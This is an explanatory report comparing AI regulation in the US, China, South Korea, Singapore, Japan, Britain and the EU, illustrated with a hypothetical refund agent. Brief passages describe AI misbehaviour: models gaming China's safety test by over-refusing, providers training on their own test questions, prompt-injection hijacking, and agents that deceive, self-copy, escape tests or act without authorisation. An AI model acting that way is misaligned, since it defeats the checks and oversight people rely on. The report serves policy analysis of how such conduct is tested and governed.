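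The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. California might still argue that obligations dating from January 2026 are not "new".

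The bill does not delay preemption, but it would give large developers a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. For much of that year, California might be unable to enforce its own framework duty even though the federal duty had not yet begun. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties apply.

States would keep their general consumer protection laws, rules for firms that use AI, and laws protecting children. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so most of the suit could probably continue. Blackburn's draft would also override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The Next Web reported the same about Anthropic's draft, although Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised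 to rewrite it.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that tried to restrain state regulation of AI without Congress. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also told agencies to look for ways to withhold certain federal funds from states with such laws, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

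The executive order directs federal agencies and does not cancel state laws, which stay in force until a court blocks them or a valid federal law displaces them. An agency can displace state law by regulation only if Congress has given it authority over the subject, and the Federal Communications Commission's authority over AI models is doubtful. The order can still discourage a state from regulating AI if the state fears a lawsuit or the loss of funds, but SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order was issued.

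### After the November 2026 elections

Congress made little progress before the elections. By early September, the FRONTIER Act had gone no further than referral to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau and colleagues.

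The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then expires. If the FRONTIER Act expires, a supporter would have to reintroduce it under a new number, with the same text or a revised one, and the committees would start over. The discussion drafts have no formal status, so they do not expire.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but think the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes that constraint and hopes it will produce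 light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

A compromise would probably resemble the FRONTIER Act, which exchanges the federal audits many Democrats want for the limits on state law the White House wants. But Democrats have less reason to give up existing state laws in California, New York and Illinois for a weak federal one, particularly as the RAISE Act takes effect two days before the new Congress begins.

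## China: filing, security assessment and fixed pass rates

In China, the state decides what a firm must test and what score it should reach. Before a company opens a chatbot to the public, it tests the model's answers against an official list of 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers should contain none of them. Officials then put their own questions to the model. The EU's Code of Practice leaves most tests and thresholds to the developer, and California and New York set neither tests nor thresholds.

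### Which services have to file

The Chinese central government's binding *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those offered through a programming interface (API). They do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public. The Chinese rules therefore do not cover a developer's internal use of its newest model, on which California and New York require confidential summaries.

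Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes ordinary public chatbots. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024, and found signs that regulators also apply the phrase to some products meant only for businesses.

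A firm that builds on another firm's filed model has a lighter duty. It registers its application with the local internet regulator, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). If the refund agent ran on a filed model and officials considered it a public service, the software firm would probably register it this way. The firm would then have to show customers the model's name and its filing or registration number.

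### From self-assessment to official testing

The provider of a new chatbot usually makes two filings. The first is an algorithm filing, which China introduced in 2022 for recommendation systems. In it, the provider describes the service and its algorithm and attaches a self-assessment. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this step is largely a formality.

The second filing applies only to generative AI and is much harder. The provider first carries out a security assessment, either itself or through an outside agency. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out how to do this. The provider had to record whether the service met each requirement and attach evidence. If the provider did the assessment itself, the report had to be signed by its legal representative and the managers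 responsible for the assessment as a whole and for its legal part.

The provider submits this report with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace authority. Officials put questions to the model before release, and the provider may have to retrain it several times before they are satisfied. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced this testing. They disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents to the national regulator, and practice may differ between provinces. A successful service completes its filing with the national CAC, which publishes the service's name.

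The official questions are secret, but people familiar with the process told the Financial Times that many concern politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. Officials also examine training data and safety procedures, according to *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many firms now only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, because officials can test a model before release and keep it offline. A provider never formally fails but may have to keep adjusting its model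 and trying again.

This evidence is from 2024, when the procedure was changing quickly and the CAC was already struggling with the number of filings. That number has since grown several times over, so officials may now test each model less thoroughly.

### The required scores

The current figures come from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the main figures from TC260's document:

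| What the provider checks | Material | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more on each of 17 risks and 20 or more on each of the other 14 | 1,000 questions for human review and 1,000 for automated review | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | At least 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
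| Refusal of questions the model should answer | At least 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, human review | All training data of each type, such as text or images | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, automated review | All training data of each type | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

Of the 17 risks with the most questions, eight are kinds of prohibited content, such as inciting subversion, harming the national image or promoting terrorism. The other nine are kinds of discrimination. The 14 risks with fewer questions include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and danger to someone's health.

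The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any filter blocks or changes it, so a provider cannot meet the requirement just by adding a list of forbidden words.

Without the limit on refusals, a model could do well on the first test by declining to answer most questions, because a refusal normally contains no prohibited content. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that avoids these too often would fail, so the provider has to train it to discuss them in terms that officials accept.

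These figures are less legally binding than they appear in the table. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and only the 90% requirement is in the standard's main text. The refusal rates, sample sizes and question-bank sizes are in an appendix labelled "for reference". TC260's earlier document let a provider explain why it had missed a requirement and how it planned to meet it. Officials therefore make the final decision, although a provider that ignored the figures would struggle to defend its report.

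### A chatbot that just passes

Suppose a company tests a text chatbot on 1,000 questions and human reviewers find 900 answers acceptable. The other 100 include false rumours, ethnic insults and private information about real people. An automated review of another 1,000 answers also finds 900 acceptable. The chatbot refuses 285 of 300 questions it should refuse and 15 of 300 it should answer.

Reviewers then read 4,000 items of training text and reject 160. If the company has ten million items, its software must check at least one million and may reject up to 20,000. Each of these results is exactly at the limit, so the chatbot passes.

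A model can pass overall while failing every sampled question on one serious risk, because the standard sets no minimum score for each risk. If a company wrote the minimum 20 questions on danger to health for a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. The model could give dangerous answers to all ten and still pass if it made no more than 90 other mistakes.

The company also writes the questions. The minimum numbers for the 31 risks add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870 and could concentrate them on risks that its model handles well. The standard encourages companies to improve a model with questions that provoke bad answers, but does not clearly require them to keep those questions out of the final test. The officials' own questions provide some protection against this, because the company cannot train on questions it has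 not seen.

The method has the advantage of being repeatable. The standard requires a mechanism for new in-house assessments after important model updates, though the provider has to judge which updates are important. A provider that replaces its model can compare the new model's score with the old one's, but the comparison is less exact if the questions have changed, and the standard recommends updating the question banks at least monthly.

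### What happens when the model acts

The required scores measure content. Reviewers could check whether the refund agent's messages to customers were insulting or false, but the test would not show whether the agent paid the same fraudster forty times. A 90% pass rate would also be far too low for an agent that takes many consequential actions in a row.

Some parts of the standard are more relevant to the risks of agents. Providers must monitor inputs for injection attacks, such as those in CAISI's hijacking tests. But under the Chinese method, reviewers only look for a monitoring system, a plan for detecting attacks, and logs, and don't have to measure how often an attack works. Services used for automatic control need safeguards suited to their risks, but the standard lists only two extra risks for them, inaccurate content and unhelpful content.

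In its earlier document, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use in writing malware or making biological weapons. The document set no tests for these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the warning.

### New rules for companions and a policy for agents

China adopted binding rules in 2026 for chatbots that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules took effect on 15 July. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and must remind users who show signs of addiction that they are talking to an AI.

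A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authority before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or when new technology changes it significantly. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they spend on the service and how it responds to people in crisis. Assessments after launch can use evidence from real conversations, which a question bank cannot supply. Provincial officials review the reports in writing each year, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before they list it.

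These rules exclude customer service tools and work assistants that do not offer continuing emotional interaction, so they would not cover the refund agent.

On 8 May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions, a policy document on agents in general. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes them as guidelines. They mainly set out rules and standards for officials to develop. A firm does not break the law just by departing from them, but an agent that generates content for the public must still comply with the 2023 measures.

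Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which translates the Opinions in full, shows that officials have considered agents' actions as well as content. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. A shop might let its agent refund up to £40, require staff approval for larger refunds, and let only a manager close a customer's account. The Opinions also call for verifiable records of agents' behaviour in key applications.

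In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where firms may use agents and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely more on self-assessment and rules set by platforms. If officials treated customer service as low-risk, a refund agent could face few outside checks even though it can make payments.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) lists unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks of agents. It also repeats a government target for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. The Opinions still describe security testing for agents as a subject for study, so if adoption meets that target, many agents could be in use before officials have agreed how to test them.

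TC260 released a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes it as a set of risk categories and recommended measures, so it adds no binding test for agents.

### Filings, removals and penalties

The number of filed services has risen quickly. Bit Wise gives the regulator's total for August 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and the latest come from the CAC's notice:

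| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 133 services that completed national filing in September and October 2026 included one human-like companion.

The CAC also runs large enforcement campaigns. In the first phase of one that began in April 2026, authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and 26,000 user accounts (Cui, 2026, *1.4万余款AI产品、2.6万余个账号被处置！网信办出手了*). In the second phase, they acted against more than 2,400 additional websites and apps, 49,000 accounts and 5.61 million pieces of content (Xinhua, 2026, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*).

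These totals are weak evidence of how well the security assessments work, because they do not separate unfiled services from other violations. Many of the published examples concern users who posted fake disaster scenes or impersonated celebrities. The examples involving agents concern sexual or other harmful material in their profiles and conversations, not actions they took through tools.

Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) describes two cases of missing security assessments. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that gave users access to several companies' models without the required assessment. Authorities warned the company, ordered it to correct the problem and told it to deal strictly with the staff responsible. A company in Sichuan also lacked the assessment and had failed to label AI-generated content, and authorities ordered it to take its app offline.

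The direct penalties are light. Where no other law sets a penalty, the 2023 measures provide for warnings, public criticism and orders to correct a violation, then suspension if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Fines under the companion rules reach only RMB 200,000 (about $30,000), and only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. Losing access to Chinese users would cost a large company far more than the fine.

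### Clear scores, secret results

Because the pass rates are fixed, a developer cannot set itself a lenient threshold, and a small company knows roughly what evidence it must prepare. An official can count the questions in the question bank and rerun a sample.

The scores are partly subjective because someone must decide whether an answer harms "the national image" or spreads harmful information. Each provider writes its own procedures for this, so two companies could judge the same answer differently. In a note on its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET questions whether authorities can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

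Outsiders cannot check how officials deal with these problems. The government publishes the names of services that complete the process, but not their scores, how many attempts failed or the official test questions. There is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but it does not apply to the scores, which would show whether a service had barely passed. A Chinese counterpart of the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI in California, would have only a model's name and filing number.

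## South Korea's AI law and the voluntary frameworks of Singapore, Japan and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding, but it sets no pass rates like China's, and the regulator has postponed most enforcement for at least the first year. Singapore gives firms more specific advice on testing agents, which they are free to ignore. Japan and Britain also rely mainly on firms' cooperation.

### Who has duties under the Korean act

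The act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which also regulates telecommunications, enforces it. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes it as the world's first general AI law to apply in full. Park, one of the act's sharper critics, sits on the presidential AI council, which has called for changes to the act's regulatory provisions.

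The duties apply to "AI business operators", meaning firms that develop and provide AI and firms that use it to provide AI products or services. In the refund example, the AI developer and the software firm are both operators. The ministry's guidelines treat the shop as a "user", which the act protects, rather than an operator, because it only uses the agent in its own business.

An operator that offers generative AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI, and must label the output. The notice can be a line in the terms of service or on the screen. The software firm would have to give the shop this notice, but the shop would not learn from it how often the agent pays the wrong person.

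### Safety duties above 10^26 operations

Article 32 of the act covers the most powerful systems. The enforcement decree, which fills in the act's details, applies it only to systems that satisfy three conditions:

- training used at least 10^26 operations, the figure that California and New York also use
- the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- its risks could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

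In spring 2026 no Korean model had reached the computing threshold, according to Park, and probably only a few American ones had.

The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents. It must submit the results to the ministry, so officials receive some evidence without asking for it. The article does not specify a test or a score.

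Park argues that the threshold needs rethinking because reasoning models and agents now get much of their ability from the computing power they use while running. A developer could make an agent more capable by letting it work longer on each task, without increasing the total computing power used to train it.

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a draft notice defining these duties more precisely. BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes three deadlines in the draft (BSA, 2026). The operator would report an accident within 24 hours of learning of it and describe its initial response within seven days of the first report. Within 15 days of the first report, it would explain the cause, the damage, how it had removed any remaining danger and how it would prevent a repeat.

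The draft's broad definition of an accident includes any case in which a failure of the AI harms someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights. BSA points out that the Korean constitution protects property, privacy and equality among other rights, so an ordinary wrong answer might count as an accident. It warns that firms would flood the ministry with trivial reports, or would assess fewer risks to have less to report. It wants the notice to cover only serious harm, such as death, severe injury or large property losses.

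The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the proposed remedy would recreate a gap in California's law, which does not always require developers to report when an agent breaks out of a test. The ministry could instead list the events it wants reported, including agent escapes and thefts of model weights, even when nobody is hurt.

Another dispute concerns firms that adapt a model. Under the draft, tuning counts towards the computing total, and a firm whose "substantial modification" brings a model within Article 32 takes on all the duties, including assessing risks from the original training, which the firm may know nothing about. The draft does not define a substantial modification, whereas the European Commission gives a figure. BSA asked the ministry to limit the firm's duties to the risks its own changes create, and to postpone the notice until a working group on reforming the act had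 finished.

### What a high-impact operator must keep

The act's other main category, high-impact AI, resembles the EU's list of high-risk uses. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten areas, including energy, medical devices, transport, hiring and loan decisions, public services and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add others by decree. A system in one of these areas is high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must check whether its system is high-impact before offering it, and can ask the ministry to confirm the result.

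Under Article 34, the operator of a high-impact system must have:

- a risk management plan
- a plan for explaining the system's results, its main criteria and the data behind it, as far as this is technically feasible
- a plan for protecting users
- people who manage and oversee the system
- documents from which someone can verify all these measures.

BKL's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's summary of the ministry's draft guidelines, mentions "sufficient evaluation" during development, real-time monitoring during use, and regular inspections to catch declining performance. Training data records should include the data's format and quantity and how the firm collected and prepared it.

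A careful software firm could use this list to build a good file for the recruitment agent, but the list also allows a thin one, because the guidelines do not specify which errors to count or how many are acceptable. Park finds that they set out broad procedures with little tailoring to particular uses. Unlike the EU's Article 12, Article 34 does not expressly require an automatic log of every action, although real-time monitoring would be difficult without one.

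Operators must also "endeavor" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they offer a product that uses high-impact AI, but they face no penalty if they do not. Public buyers must give priority to products that have been assessed, so a firm that sells only to private companies has less reason to carry out an assessment. In May 2026 the ministry proposed a scheme for confirming which AI products deserve priority in public procurement, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

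### How Korea would class an agent

Autonomy affects how a product is classified much more in South Korea than in the EU, although neither of the Korean law's two main categories depends on whether the product is an agent. The ministry's guidelines narrowed several of the high-impact areas to systems that work without people. For hiring, they cover only full automation, so a Korean provider can often avoid the high-impact category by having a recruiter approve each decision, which would not take an EU provider out of the high-risk class.

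| Agent | Probable class in Korea | Evidence the provider owes |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Generative AI, not high-impact | Notice to users and labels on output |
| Recruitment agent that rejects applicants by itself | High-impact | The plans and documents in Article 34 |
| Recruitment agent whose rankings a recruiter reviews | Generative AI, probably not high-impact | Notice to users and labels on output |
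| Agent that meets the three conditions in the decree | Covered by Article 32 | Results of risk management, sent to the ministry |

An agent can belong to both of the stricter categories at once, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Although the focus is on full automation, the guidelines also cover some loan reviews that AI heavily influences but does not fully automate.

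The ministry's approach focuses on decisions that no person checks, where an agent's mistakes affect people most directly. It works badly if the check is a formality. A recruiter who approves 2,000 rejections with one click has not examined them, but the provider could cite the click as human involvement. The ministry has said that few current uses qualify as high-impact, apart from highly automated vehicles.

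The act also protects the wrong party in some cases. When an employer buys a recruitment agent, the "user" whom the provider must inform and protect is the employer. The applicant is an affected person, whom the statute mentions only in its provisions on impact assessments. Park traces this to the ministry's wish to spare ordinary businesses from regulation. The guidelines partly correct it by recommending that providers consider affected people too, but this recommendation has no clear basis in the statute. The guidelines also do not bind the courts, so a judge could still decide that employers are operators.

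Park also finds no rule in the act on who takes over the provider's duties when someone substantially alters an agent or changes its purpose. If an employer turned a general office agent into a hiring tool, it would be unclear who had to write the file.

### Investigations, fines and the grace period

The ministry can order an operator to correct a violation or suspend its service, and can fine it up to KRW 30 million (about $20,000). BKL's examples of what can lead to a fine are failing to tell users about the AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea, and disobeying a corrective order. Missing test records are not among them, so the ministry would probably have to order the firm to produce proper records and could fine it only if it refused. Suspension would matter far more to a large developer than the fine.

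Large foreign operators must have a representative in Korea whom officials can ask for documents. The duty applies, for example, to a firm with annual turnover of at least KRW 1 trillion (roughly $670 million) or an average of a million Korean users in the last quarter of the previous year.

For now, the ministry is using few of these powers. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports a grace period of at least one year in which the ministry generally defers both investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says* reports that only the fines are on hold and that officials can still inspect premises and demand data, but Park agrees with the American agency. The grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it, according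 to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

Critics see this as a way of neutralising the law. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Amazon's cloud business, by contrast, presents Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment as a model for other countries, as 심 reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (2026).

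The ministry had good reason to delay the fines, because it published most of its final guidelines on the day the act took effect and firms had no time to prepare. The reason for delaying investigations is weaker. Officials could have read a sample of files, without fining anyone, to learn whether firms were keeping usable records before penalties began.

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the act, as 안 reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). One would require operators to set the limits of an agent's permissions in advance and manage the security and malfunction risks of connecting it to outside systems. That requirement would suit the refund agent better than anything now in the act. Another bill would let the government designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety.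 All nine were still pending in early August.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on the same day that the Korean act took effect. The Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework creates no offences or fines, and the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance.

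Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help end users act responsibly. Under the first part, a firm decides what an agent may access before deciding how to test it. For example, a shop could let its refund agent read orders but not change them, and cap each payment at £40.

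The framework advises firms to test several aspects of an agent's work before release. Tests of *task completion* check whether the agent does what the user asked, such as paying the customer with the broken kettle the right amount. Tests of *policy compliance* check whether it follows the organisation's rules, for instance by refusing a late return or passing a large refund to staff. Tests of *tool use* check whether it calls the right tools in the right order with the right inputs. An agent that pays before checking the order would fail the tool-use test even if the customer was owed the money.

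Firms should also test the whole workflow, not just single steps. If the payment service responds slowly, for example, the refund agent might try again and pay the customer twice. The final message to the customer would look correct, and only a record of the whole run would show the second payment. The framework also recommends realistic test conditions and repeated runs, since an agent may act differently on the same request. Firms should test agents that work together both individually and as a group.

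This is closer to what an agent does than China's question banks or the "sufficient evaluation" in Korea's draft guidelines are. But the framework sets no pass rate, so two shops could run the same tests and accept very different numbers of wrong payments.

After release, firms should monitor the agent and decide what to log based on how they will use the records, giving priority to high-risk actions such as financial transactions and database changes. They should also set alerts for unusual behaviour and decide in advance what each alert will trigger. For the refund agent, a third payment to the same account in a week could suspend further refunds until someone reviews the case.

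The framework recommends *human approval* at points where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. A firm may also require approval when an agent behaves unusually, for example by trying to reach a system outside its task. Asking a person to approve every £5 refund would defeat the purpose of the agent and teach staff to approve requests without reading them, so the firm has to choose a threshold. The framework therefore advises firms to train the people who supervise agents and to check whether their supervision works.

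### How the guidance could acquire legal force

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that organisations need not follow the framework but remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A customer who suffered a loss could cite the framework as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. A court would not have to accept that, but a shop that had tested nothing would be in a worse position than one with a full set of test results.

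Contracts are the quickest way to make the advice binding between particular firms. The shop could require the software firm to follow the framework and sue for breach if it did not. But a general promise to follow the framework would be hard to enforce, because much of the advice depends on the software firm's judgement. The shop would do better to copy specific duties into the contract, such as logging every payment and handing over test results before each update.

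Singapore's government could extend the tests' reach by making them a condition of its tenders. Suppliers would then have to produce the results to win the work, and many would probably offer the same evidence to private customers. Sector regulators could go further by writing parts of the framework into licence conditions or treating it as the standard they expect in an inspection. Each of these steps would need a separate decision by a buyer or a regulator.

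### Japan and Britain

The main purpose of Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is to encourage AI research and use. Park describes its approach as soft law that relies on government guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. Businesses are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and officials can look into cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give advice. The act does not require the maker of a refund agent to test the agent or keep a technical file, and it does not fine firms that reject the advice.

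Britain has left most AI regulation to existing sector regulators since a 2023 white paper, which said the government would not assign risk levels to whole technologies. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading developers' models by agreement, which lets technical staff study them before public release. The institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. These limits showed early, when developers reportedly failed to give the access they had promised at Bletchley Park.

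The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. A narrow statute could give the institute a right of access and leave everything else voluntary. This would make it unlawful for developers to refuse access, without requiring Parliament to choose tests or thresholds.

### Vietnam, India, Brazil and Canada

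Vietnam comes closer than India, Brazil or Canada to making test evidence compulsory. Its general AI law, passed on 10 December 2025 and in force since 1 March 2026, requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems. India's government concluded in guidelines of November 2025 that it did not yet need a separate AI law, and left regulation to sector regulators and existing statutes. Brazil's Senate has approved a general AI bill, No. 2338 of 2023, but the Chamber of Deputies was still reviewing it in spring 2026, according to Park. Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, from which Korea took the term "high-impact", expired when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025.

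## Privacy, financial, medical and liability rules for firms that deploy agents

A shop that uses a refund agent has few duties under the AI statutes. Its agent is not high-risk in the EU, and the California and New York laws apply only to developers of frontier models. The shop has more duties under older laws, which govern how it handles customers' bank details and what it owes a customer misled by the agent.

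In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal applied ordinary negligence law to a chatbot's false statement. The chatbot on Air Canada's website had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812 because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A shop whose agent wrongly promised a refund could be held liable in the same way, and test results would be its best evidence that it had taken care.

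### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a shop whose agent reads EU customers' names, addresses and payment details. The shop is the *controller*, since it decides why and how to use the data. The firm that supplies the agent is usually a *processor*, which handles the data on the shop's behalf. A controller must be able to show that it complies, so a shop without records can be in breach even if no customer was harmed.

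A controller must carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before it uses data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the use, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority before using the data. Otherwise the controller keeps the assessment and provides it only if the authority asks.

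Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, advises in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent does not always require an impact assessment, depending on its task and type. But a controller that adds an agent must analyse the risks again and review any existing assessment. The refund agent might not need an assessment, but the recruitment agent would, because the GDPR expressly requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about people.

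Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can normally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats a decision as significant if it could, for example, have a lasting effect on someone or exclude them from something. Rejecting a job applicant would meet that test, but refusing a £40 refund probably would not.

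A firm can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the recruitment agent's ranking could be a decision even if a recruiter sends the rejections. Also in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in decisions to block drivers suspected of fraud. The AEPD wants firms to give reviewers enough time and information for each decision, and to audit regularly whether the supervision works. The recruiter's one-click approval of 2,000 rejections might satisfy South Korea's guidelines, but it would be poor evidence of human involvement under Article 22.

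The AEPD also recommends several kinds of evidence that suit agents:

- a fixed set of test cases with known correct results, which the firm can run again after each change
- a record of the inputs, intermediate steps and settings behind a decision, so that someone can repeat it
- control over when each update goes live, and a way to return to the previous version.

The guidance includes a design check called the "Rule of 2". An agent should not do all three of these without human supervision: process information from untrusted sources, access sensitive information, and act automatically. The refund agent does all three when it reads a stranger's email, looks up an order and sends money. The shop could pass the check by having a person approve payments or by keeping sensitive data away from the agent. The AEPD calls the rule a starting point because it covers security but not whether the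 agent treats customers fairly.

Data protection law also limits how much evidence a firm may keep. Detailed logs contain customers' messages and can reveal how individual employees work. The AEPD advises firms to log only what they need, replace names with codes and set dates for deletion. A shop could preserve some evidence of gradual drift by keeping coded payment records longer than conversations.

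The AEPD describes its guidance as an introductory study. The guidance is not binding in itself, but the GDPR is, with maximum fines of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaching people's rights, and half those amounts for failing to do an impact assessment. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because its software had rejected credit card applicants with good credit records and the company had not properly explained why. Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 over the algorithms that managed its riders, and the breaches included failing to do an impact assessment.

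### Banks and payment firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It covers an agent as part of a company's information technology. Each company must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and, at least once a year, test the systems behind its critical or important functions. Supervisors also require some companies to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years.

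The company must send a first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning about it. Contracts for critical or important functions must let the company and its supervisor inspect the supplier. A bank that builds an agent on a bought model can therefore insist on more access than the shop is likely to get.

DORA mainly aims to keep systems secure and available. If a criminal hijacked a bank's agent and moved customers' money, the bank would probably have to report it, provided the damage was large enough. If the agent worked normally but misjudged who should receive a payment, it is less clear that the error would count as an incident.

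US banks have had guidance since 2011 on *model risk*, the risk of losses or bad decisions from a quantitative model that is wrong or misused. It told banks to have models validated by people independent of the developers and to monitor the results. Three federal agencies replaced this guidance in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applications but not an agent that uses a language model to handle them.

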